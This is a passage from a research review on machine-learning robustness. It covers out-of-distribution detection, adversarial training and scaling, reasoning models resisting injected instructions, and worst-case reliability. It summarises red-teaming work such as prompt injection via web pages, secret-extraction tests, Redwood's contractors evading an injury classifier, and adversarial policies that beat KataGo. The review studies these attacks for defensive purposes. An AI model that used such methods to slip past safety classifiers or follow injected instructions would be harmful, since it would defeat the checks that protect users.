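Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the difference to the training outliers. In the small experiments, the 300,000 random outliers resembled the unfamiliar test images, so the network had in effect been trained on similar examples. In the large experiments the two overlapped less, and detection got worse as the distance between them grew. A developer who knows what strange inputs to expect can therefore use the method with some confidence, but safety researchers usually worry about inputs that nobody expected.

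Outlier Exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on known classes when conditions change. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that it improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most unseen classes but lowered its accuracy on shifted images of the known classes by more than 10%. A network that learns to assign low confidence to unusual inputs may do the same for unusual images of known classes, such as a cat in fog.

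Wang, Vaze and Han propose a measure that counts a shifted picture as handled correctly if the classifier either labels it correctly or flags it when the label would have been wrong. Flagging a foggy picture of a cat that the classifier can recognise then counts as a mistake, whereas it would raise an AUROC for detecting fog.

### Uncertainty is not unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that a low confidence score means the classifier can't decide which known class an input belongs to, whereas OOD detection must determine whether it belongs to any of them. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what separates both from dogs. If a dog shares a feature with trucks, the network may classify it as a truck with high confidence.

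Detection methods can mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones and vice versa. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a computer and a cup, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give even though nothing in the picture is new. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with images of unseen classes, the AUROC was about 60%, not much better than guessing. They also tested 14 networks with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, and on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too.

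Detectors that measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures avoid the label question, but they can use only what the network has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, it gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7%.

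The objection is strongest for classifiers with few classes. A network trained on 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, has to represent much more of each image. Li and colleagues measured how much by training a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a network's features. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it would not have examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with those examples, the largest network they tested, pretrained on a huge collection of web images, was more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on difficult unseen classes.

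They call this remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. But real detectors did considerably worse than the linear classifier, even on large networks. Much of the information was present in the features, but the detectors had no way to select the useful parts without information about the unfamiliar images. Scaling improved detection in their experiments, but slowly on the hard cases.

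Some of the failures that Li and colleagues report are less worrying than they sound. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it then treated over 95% of the examples from a second dataset as familiar. The second dataset poses the same task with different sentences, so users may want the model to answer these examples. This reasoning doesn't apply to the failures on dogs and aeroplanes.

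### Vision-language models

CLIP can also detect unfamiliar inputs without training on ImageNet, using its confidence in the best-matching class name as the score. In Galil and colleagues' study, the best version of CLIP detected unseen classes better than 96% of the other models, though it did well mainly at lower difficulty levels.

Wang, Vaze and Han found that open-set scores and out-of-distribution detection scores rose together across most training methods. CLIP fitted this pattern when they trained only a simple classifier on top of its features, but not when they used it without further training or retrained the whole network.

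Contamination is hard to avoid even in principle for models like CLIP, whose training pictures from the web probably included many of the "unseen" classes. A food app built on CLIP may reject a selfie because CLIP has learned to recognize faces. Rejecting inputs outside a given list of classes is enough for many products, but it doesn't show that a model can detect kinds of input that were absent from its training data.

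### How much accuracy explains

A squared correlation is the share of variation in one measure that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. With rank correlations, it is the share of variation in the rankings.

| Comparison | Correlation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues: one network on TinyImageNet, better and better training | 93% | 86% |
| Vaze and colleagues: ImageNet networks, hard unseen classes | 88% | 77% |
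| Vaze and colleagues: ImageNet networks, easy unseen classes | 63% | 40% |
| Galil and colleagues: 525 ImageNet classifiers | 65% (rank) | 42% |
| Galil and colleagues: the most accurate fifth | 34–43% (rank) | 12–18% |
| Krumpl and colleagues: one network design, 56 recipes, 21 detectors | 4% (rank) | Under 1% |

Accuracy thus explains most of the gain in detection when researchers properly train a weak classifier, and roughly two-fifths to three-quarters of the differences among ImageNet networks of many designs. It explains little among the best classifiers, and almost nothing when only the training recipe and the detector vary. The single capability trend that Hendrycks and Mazeika drew describes the lower and middle range fairly well, but it flattens or breaks up near the top. Waiting for better classifiers to solve the problem therefore means relying on the part of the range where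 accuracy and detection are most weakly linked.

None of this counts against detectors that leave the classifier unchanged, since their gains are entirely above the trend. But a paper that trains its own network has to compare it with a plain classifier trained equally well. Results from Vaze and colleagues suggest that several well-known open-set recognition methods would have lost most of their lead in that comparison.

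## Robustness to deliberate attack and the effect of scale

A classifier's ordinary accuracy predicts fairly well how it will handle foggy images or cartoons, but very poorly how it will handle deliberate attacks. The ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, but 0% after AutoAttack makes barely visible changes to them.

Ordinary networks score close to zero under strong attack whatever their accuracy, so robustness to attack barely rises with general capability. Almost all the robustness that a training method adds therefore counts as differential safety progress, which makes this area the best candidate for such progress.

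### Accuracy under the worst allowed change

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change:

robust accuracy = average over pictures of min over δ in S of 1[f(x + δ) = y].

Here f is the classifier, x a picture, y its correct label and δ a change from the allowed set S. The bracket is one if the classifier is right and zero if it is wrong. On CIFAR-10, S usually contains every change that shifts each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A picture counts as a failure if even one change in S makes the classifier wrong.

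Nobody can try every allowed change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the pictures the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit on its accuracy under attack, which a better attack can lower. The pretrained network that Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika reported at 57.4% in 2019 is listed at 54.9% on the leaderboard. Another entry fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when researchers added one more attack to AutoAttack.

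Some defences only make the attack harder to run, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) generally excludes defences that rely on randomness or deprive an attack of the gradients it follows.

### Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

min over θ of the average over pictures of [max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)].

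θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose weights that keep even that loss low. In practice, the attack at each training step is short, often ten small moves. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost at nine times that of an ordinary training step.

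Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures because it pushes the network away from cues that are useful but fragile. Suppose that the fine texture of fur identifies cats correctly 95% of the time and the shape of the ears 87% of the time, and that a tiny change to the picture can reverse the texture cue but not the shape cue. A network that relies on texture scores 95% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack, while one that relies on shape, as adversarial training encourages, scores 87% on both.

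The network also has more to learn, since it must correctly classify the slightly altered versions of each picture as well as the original. Larger networks and more data should therefore reduce the loss of accuracy, and the leaderboard is consistent with this. An adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 87.1% on unaltered pictures, 7.6 points below the ordinary network, while the top entry scores 93.7%, only 1.1 points below. The second gap understates the loss, because the top entry is much larger than the ordinary network and was trained on far more pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which is about 6 points above the top entry.

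### Sources of the leaderboard gains

These entries come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. The two numbers after "WideResNet", a common type of network, give its depth and width.

| Network and training | Synthetic pictures added | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | None | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training, 2018 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
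| WideResNet-34-10, better method, 2022 | None | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2024 | 20 million | 92.2% | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Robust accuracy has risen by 29.7 points since the 2018 entry. The 2022 entry achieved about 14 of those points with the same network design and no added pictures, so that gain came from better training methods. Progress of that kind then nearly stopped, and the best entry without added pictures, from 2024, scores 58.1%. The other 15.7 points came mainly from synthetic pictures, larger networks and more compute, although some methods also improved.

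Two comparisons help separate the effect of data from the effect of network size. One 2024 method scored 57.1% on WideResNet-34-10 without extra images, and 67.7% on a shallower network with 20 million synthetic images. To test size, a 2021 project trained three networks with the same 100 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy rose from 58.5% on the smallest network to 66.1% on the largest, while ordinary accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 88.7%. When networks are trained against attacks, increasing their size can therefore improve robustness much more than ordinary accuracy.

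The synthetic pictures come from image generators that other researchers built for general purposes, so about half of the progress since 2018 depended on capability research and computing power. Neither would have helped much without adversarial training, since an ordinarily trained classifier still has near-zero accuracy under attack even with better generators and bigger networks. By the 2022 standard, the teams that used these resources made differential progress, even though they did not create them.

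The progress is also narrow. Croce and colleagues tested three adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest simulated fog. The networks scored between 22% and 39%, while the ordinary network scored 74%. Adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions, but a high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee robustness to any particular one.

### How far scaling can go on images

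Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. To the results they fitted a formula like those that developers use to plan language models. With perfect synthetic pictures it is

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E,

where L is now a loss that combines attacked and unaltered pictures, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Poorer pictures raise that floor. In one version of the fit, it was 0.56 with one of the best generators available and 0.48 with perfect pictures.

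The formula was useful for planning because it suggested that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute as the previous best result from ordinary WideResNets, but trained a network less than a third of the size and gained about one percentage point of robust accuracy. With more compute, they reached the 73.7% at the top of the leaderboard.

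They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, about the same as people's, and that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times the compute used for their own record, and 25,000 of the best chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to do it. Hendrycks and Woodside had written in 2022 that adversarial robustness had no economically feasible scaling laws, and if this estimate is correct, they were right about CIFAR-10.

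The ceiling exists partly because some of the test pictures are invalid. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some of these clearly showed a different one. If people would have got every picture that didn't fool the network right, their average on the full test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

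The two ceilings agree strikingly well, but three judges from the same team are a small sample. The compute estimate is even less reliable, because it extrapolates across nine powers of ten and assumes methods stay the same. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had already reported that larger models brought less than proportionate gains.

Scaling has worked better on ImageNet. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, cite a 2024 project that adversarially trained a network of about a billion parameters on about 5 billion examples. The network reached 71% robust accuracy, more than 10 points above earlier work, and 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images. The attacker could change each colour value by only 4 levels, so the robust accuracy figure isn't comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

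The 73.7% result still ranks first on CIFAR-10, but the ranking may be out of date. In late summer 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded that RobustBench's code had last changed in March. Methods continue to improve at fixed network sizes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a five-point gain for a small network against a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a low-compute form of adversarial training on a small network, 0.46 points above the best earlier method of that kind. Neither result changes the estimate of what scaling would require.

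Scale looks more effective in some studies because they define attack more loosely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the failure rate by about 13 points, and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by about 3. But the attacks were distortions such as coloured patterns, fog and artistic renditions, which nobody had optimised against the model being tested. The results should therefore be grouped with those for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, where general capability was already known to help.

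### Model size and adversarial training in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size more directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion. They adapted most of them to simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam, and attacked them by adding text to the input. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that a model handles correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so mistakes the model makes without an attack don't count against its robustness.

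Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer. Accuracy on spam without an attack was at least 98% at every size, so it could not have been used to predict which models would resist.

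Adversarial training worked much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so the trade-off between robustness and accuracy seen in image classifiers is not universal.

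Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute. They also resisted attacks better when the adversarial text appeared in a slightly different position than in training. No model resisted reliably when that text was at the very beginning of the input.

Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. When they plotted attacker compute against defender compute on logarithmic scales, the slope was below one for every model size. With a slope of 0.8, for example, the attacker would need 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as much compute each time the defender doubled its own. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times as much compute, and the attacker would need only 256 times as much.

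By that measure attackers gain at any fixed model size, but increasing model size shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. If this continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, and the evidence comes from one kind of defence and fairly small models. The slope also doesn't account for how often each side has to use that compute. A defender trains a model once, while the attacker in this study had to search again for every input. An attacker who finds a reusable attack would not have to repeat the search.

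The result was clearer for Qwen2.5 chat models, which had been through safety training. The larger ones refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. This is the opposite of the weak negative correlations that Ren and colleagues found for jailbreaks in 2024. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from the same safety training, in which case the benefit of size would depend on that training.

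### More reasoning at run time

Besides making a model larger, developers can use more compute by giving a reasoning model longer to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models harder to attack. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks and no information about the attacks.

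In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to use a web page that contained hostile instructions to answer a question. When the model reasoned more, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero, although in some cases it rose at first. These tasks had clear rules, and it was easy to tell whether an attack had worked.

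With requests for harmful information, however, attackers kept finding wordings that made it unclear whether an answer broke the rules, and more reasoning did not resolve the ambiguity. This makes sense, because thinking longer helps a model apply existing rules but can't supply missing ones.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in 12 open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. It also protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

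These gains disappear if the attacker can read the reasoning. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens does so is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. For another model, R1-Qwen-14B, the share of reasoning chains free of injected material fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit rose. This is serious if an attack makes the model reveal a password in its reasoning, but may be harmless if the model mentions a hostile instruction and then ignores it.

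More reasoning helped much less against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning in the OpenAI tests lowered the success rate of one set of image attacks only from 46% to 39%. They suspected that reasoning can't counter an attack if the model doesn't perceive the image correctly.

To test this, they compared three related models with no, some and extensive adversarial training. The models correctly answered 0%, 23% and 61%, respectively, of one set of questions about attacked images. The team then told each model to ignore any text in the image and measured how hard it was to force a particular response. The instruction made the most robust model considerably harder to attack, made little difference to the middle one and did not help the least robust. A larger reasoning model likewise gained little from extra reasoning until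 the team adversarially trained the part that processes images.

Under the 2022 test, extra reasoning is a capability method because it improves mathematics and coding along with robustness. It therefore produces a model C, not a model B. Adversarial training of the image component comes closer to producing a model B, and combining it with extra reasoning did better than extra reasoning alone.

### Comparisons of AI agents

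Neither the 2025 public competition nor the 2026 audit of safety benchmarks found a reliable link between capability and resistance to attack when comparing models from different developers. Unlike the experiments on run-time reasoning, these comparisons do not hold safety training constant.

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on the failures of AI agents. Agents' success rate on one test of web tasks rose from about 14% to 62% in roughly 18 months, but Albayaydh et al. judged that agents still obeyed malicious or unclear instructions too often for most safety-critical uses. This is weak evidence that safety progress and capability progress are separate, because the review did not calculate a correlation and only two of the papers were mainly about safety or security.

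### Smarter models against smarter attackers

Zaremba and colleagues point out that image classifiers have outperformed people on ImageNet for nearly a decade and still misclassify images with changes that nobody can see. Go programs that play better than any person have also lost to simple attacks. This record is discouraging for the argument that the problem can be left to scale because a really intelligent system would not call a panda a gibbon over a few altered pixels.

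More capable models make fewer mistakes, but an attacker searches for the ones that remain. If one in a million allowed changes to an input fools a classifier, random noise will almost never produce that change, but a good search may find it immediately. Capability helps more when the model can recognise the attack, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. A model that can distinguish whose instructions it should follow has a basis for ignoring the hidden one, and more reasoning gives it more chances to detect it.

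The opposing argument is that attackers also improve. Hendrycks and Woodside expected attacks to become more powerful as models became more intelligent, and Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute. They add that more capable models are more attractive targets. But attackers can improve and still succeed less often if the resources needed for a successful attack grow faster than the resources they have. The experiments on larger models leave open whether this happens, and settling it would require measuring both attackers and defenders.

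The 2022 claim that general capability barely helps against attack therefore holds best for images, where classifiers given ordinary training are still almost defenceless, however accurate they become. Even there it needs qualifying, because better image generators and larger networks have made adversarial training much more effective. The claim no longer holds for text attacks on tasks with clear rules, where a general improvement in reasoning made attacks less successful without any special defence. The evidence still mostly supports the claim for harmful requests.

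Developers now build reasoning into their models for commercial reasons, so the models gain some resistance to injected instructions without a dedicated defence. A new defence against such instructions has to outperform a model that uses the same amount of compute to reason for longer.

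## Average performance and worst-case reliability

The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench correctly classifies 73.7% of test images under attack. This score is an average over images, each tested under the worst allowed change. Two networks with the same score can therefore fail in different ways, one with errors spread across the classes and the other with errors on nearly every frog.

Most other robustness scores are averages. In a blog post on testing, DeepMind (2019) wrote that the usual practice of training a system on one set of data and testing it on another measures average-case performance, and argued that developers also need acceptable performance in the worst case. Some safety researchers go further and think average robustness scores measure the wrong thing, because a system can steadily improve on typical difficult inputs and still fail disastrously on a few others.

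### Four summaries of the same failures

Suppose engineers test two pedestrian detectors on ten equally common road scenes, six by day and four by night. They run each detector many times on every scene, with slightly different camera noise each time, and record how often it misses the pedestrian. The failure rates in this example are invented.

| Detector | Daytime scenes | Night scenes | Average | Worst group | Worst fifth of scenes | Worst scene |
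|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 9% | 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 9% |
| F | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 18% | 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 18% |

The worst-group figure is the higher of the average failure rates for day and night. The worst-fifth figure is a tail measure that averages the two highest scene failure rates, regardless of group.

Detector F is better on average and in its worst group, but worse in the tail and on its worst scene. A single daytime scene causes almost two-thirds of its failures. The worst-group figure doesn't show this because the other five daytime scenes are easy, so its usefulness depends on how the groups are defined. A tail measure needs no groups, but it requires repeated trials to find the failure rate on each scene. Performance on the worst input matters most when an attacker chooses the inputs, but it is the hardest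 to measure because the worst scene on the road is probably not among the ten.

Current models can perform very poorly on some groups of questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests models that process both images and text, and sorts its questions by visual ability. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall accuracy rose. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models tested answered 461 of the 2,876 questions incorrectly in all three runs, including 61.8% of the counting questions. A developer could not have fixed those failures by taking a vote among several of the models.

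### Nines of reliability

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest counting reliability in nines. A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine divides the failure rate by ten.

On this scale, some impressive gains look small. Raising ImageNet accuracy from ResNet-50's 76% to 91% increases reliability from about 0.6 nines to 1.0. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44.0% to 73.7% since 2018, or from 0.25 nines to 0.58. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds a whole nine, though it would hardly show on a graph of accuracy.

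Hendrycks and Mazeika say that for most hazards, people can accept the remaining risk once reliability is high enough. They make an exception for existential risks, because humanity couldn't survive even one such catastrophe. If these catastrophes arrived at random at a constant rate, each extra nine of reliability would make civilisation last ten times as long on average. They call this model simplistic, partly because growing use can cancel the gain, as it did for the driverless taxis.

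A reliability figure expressed in nines is still an average. A system that is 99.99% reliable overall (four nines) can fail on one in ten inputs from a group that makes up a thousandth of its use.

A high average can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly every time, and has a 90% chance of answering each of the other 20 correctly on any one try. Its expected score on a single try is 98%. If a question counts only when the model gets it right on all five of five independent tries, the expected score falls to about 92%. In nines, this is a drop from 1.7 to 1.1.

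Small failure rates matter more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. If an agent needs 100 steps and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, it completes the task only 37% of the time. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, it completes the task 99% of the time. Agents can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so this calculation underestimates their success on tasks that allow a second attempt.

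### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether an average is good enough depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, taken over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

For an app that sorts holiday photographs, distribution shift is plausibly a temporary problem rather than a disaster. If a new style of hat confuses the app, it will perform badly for a while, but its developers can add the new pictures to the training data, so they don't need to anticipate every new style.

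Christiano expresses the goal as a limit on how far the system falls short of one that always acts as people want:

total shortfall ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T.

Here ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes them into account, and T is the total number of decisions. If T grows a hundredfold, the limit on the total shortfall grows only tenfold, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision shrinks. Mathematicians can prove such a limit for certain simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but has no proof.

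The limit doesn't help when ρ is enormous, because knowing that losses will average out over a million decisions is useless if one decision can destroy everything of value. A low-stakes setting doesn't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world in which no single decision does much harm, but AI systems make things worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

Christiano argues for worst-case guarantees in high-stakes settings, where a powerful system that fails badly might do irreversible damage before anyone can retrain it. Good average performance on the training data is not enough in these settings, because the system may still fail on new kinds of input or, with very small probability, on familiar kinds. In 2018 he considered this difficulty one of the most likely reasons people might be unable to align AI built with ordinary machine learning.

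Christiano was most concerned about malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, rather than failures of incompetence. He hoped developers could find or rule out malign failures by training adversaries to search for them, proving mathematically that certain failures can't occur, or examining the model's internals. Each method has a serious weakness. Proof requires an exact definition of a catastrophe, which nobody knows how to write, and a search can always miss something. To illustrate the second problem, Christiano supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A team would then find about 24 failures in a year of testing, and a million copies of the system would encounter about 20 more in a year of use.

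The criticism of average scores is weaker when the stakes are low. For a photo app, ImageNet-C measures roughly the right thing, provided its corruptions resemble those users encounter. The criticism is much stronger for systems that can kill people or do other permanent damage, which are the systems safety researchers cite to justify robustness work.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to achieve very high reliability on a deliberately simple task that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which reads three sentences from a story and adds a fourth in which no character may be injured. One language model writes possible sentences, and a second model, the classifier, rejects those that seem to describe an injury. A "catastrophe" occurs when the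 classifier accepts a sentence that does describe one.

The researchers began with stories from a fan fiction site, then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on the examples they found. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier labeled as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's injury score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

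Ziegler and colleagues also set a very cautious threshold. The filter rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. It threw out roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, but raters thought the stories were almost as good as unfiltered ones. This option isn't available on every task. A story has many acceptable next sentences, but a driverless taxi that rejected a quarter of the safe ways to proceed would sometimes block the road.

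| Measure | Before the attacks | After training on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious passages missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

People labeled more than 100,000 passages for the random test, but it did not detect a difference between the two classifiers. Both were about 99.9% reliable on injurious passages, yet a contractor could still find a failure in either one in under half an hour. Failures took longer to find in one classifier than in the other, an improvement that did not show up in average performance.

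The improvement was also smaller than it first appeared. The researchers later wrote that they had fallen well short of their aim and that their original announcement was too positive. After the paper was published, one of them spent about 40 minutes using the tool to produce a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as a passage that only implied an earlier death, so the classifier had little training on blatant ones.

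They also found that the classifier had learned surprisingly little from the rewritten passages. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled over 99% of the held-out rewritten passages harmless, although most of these passages described injuries. They suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of their own attacks. They did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work, because better choices might have changed the result. For example, they had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks.

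The classifier often failed because it didn't understand that a passage implied an injury, and a larger model would have understood more. In their reassessment, the researchers concluded that using a larger model to improve their results would have taught them little about alignment. They wanted future tasks in which only a competent model could cause a catastrophe, so that greater competence alone could not remove the failures. A worst-case test can therefore also measure general capability, if the worst failures come from incompetence.

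### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

If strong average performance led to worst-case reliability anywhere, we would expect to see it in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays far better than any person, and it learned by playing against itself, so it has always trained against an opponent.

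In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its replies. An early version got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and repeated the attack. This time, the attacker induced KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

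The resulting program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. More search reduced the attacker's success, but KataGo still lost 72% of games with 10 million steps of search per move. Amateurs could beat the attacker, so it was not a better Go player than KataGo. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

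Later attempts to repair the weakness had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developer had already adopted the first, which added ring positions to the program's training. For the other two, the researchers ran nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. The table gives results with 65,536 search steps per move.

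| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on known ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 78% |

After the nine rounds, the defended program beat every earlier attacker, and the original attack no longer worked on the retrained KataGo. On a static benchmark of ring positions, the problem would have looked solved. New attackers then found rings of a slightly different shape. People handle these variations easily, but the programs had evidently not learned the general idea. One attacker also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

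Repairs did increase the compute needed for attacks. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program from the nine rounds, beat that program 81% of the time at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker that won 42% at the highest search setting needed 26% of the program's training compute. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually succeed. In their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to withstand them, so reducing the compute needed to find attacks would help most.

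*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the original Go result to question the common assumption that more capable systems will naturally become robust. It suggests that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average capability. The Go result shows that the gap can be large even in a game with clear rules and few legal moves, but it doesn't show how large the gap will be elsewhere. Some language models resist injected instructions better when they reason for longer, and a language model might learn a general idea such as "ignore orders from web pages" more easily than KataGo learned about rings.

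### The cost of a clean record

Testing alone can seldom establish high reliability, because it takes so many trials. If a system fails with probability q on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is

(1 − q)ᴺ.

If a system has probability q of failing each independent trial, its chance of passing all N trials is (1 − q)^N, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/N. After N trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. At that confidence level, showing four nines of reliability (a failure rate below one in 10,000) takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and each further nine takes ten times as many. If one trial fails, showing four nines takes about 47,000 trials in total.

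A perfect score on all 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A would thus support only about 3.4 nines of reliability, and resisting all 410 harmful requests in HarmBench would support about 2.1. These figures hold only if the test inputs are a random sample of what the system will meet in use, which isn't true of either benchmark.

Worst-group claims require more testing. If a group makes up 1% of use, testers need about 3 million random trials to collect 30,000 from that group, unless they can seek out such cases. Comparing two reliable systems also takes a lot of testing. To tell the Redwood classifier from one that missed half as many injuries, the researchers would have needed roughly 30,000 injurious passages. Only about one in forty of their test passages was injurious, so people would have had to label more than a million.

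Random tests give almost no information about how likely very rare failures are. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) note that when a failure is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n inputs will nearly always contain none. Testers then can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The difference could matter for a system that handles billions of requests, because it might fail at the first rate but almost certainly wouldn't at the second.

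### Estimating failures too rare to sample

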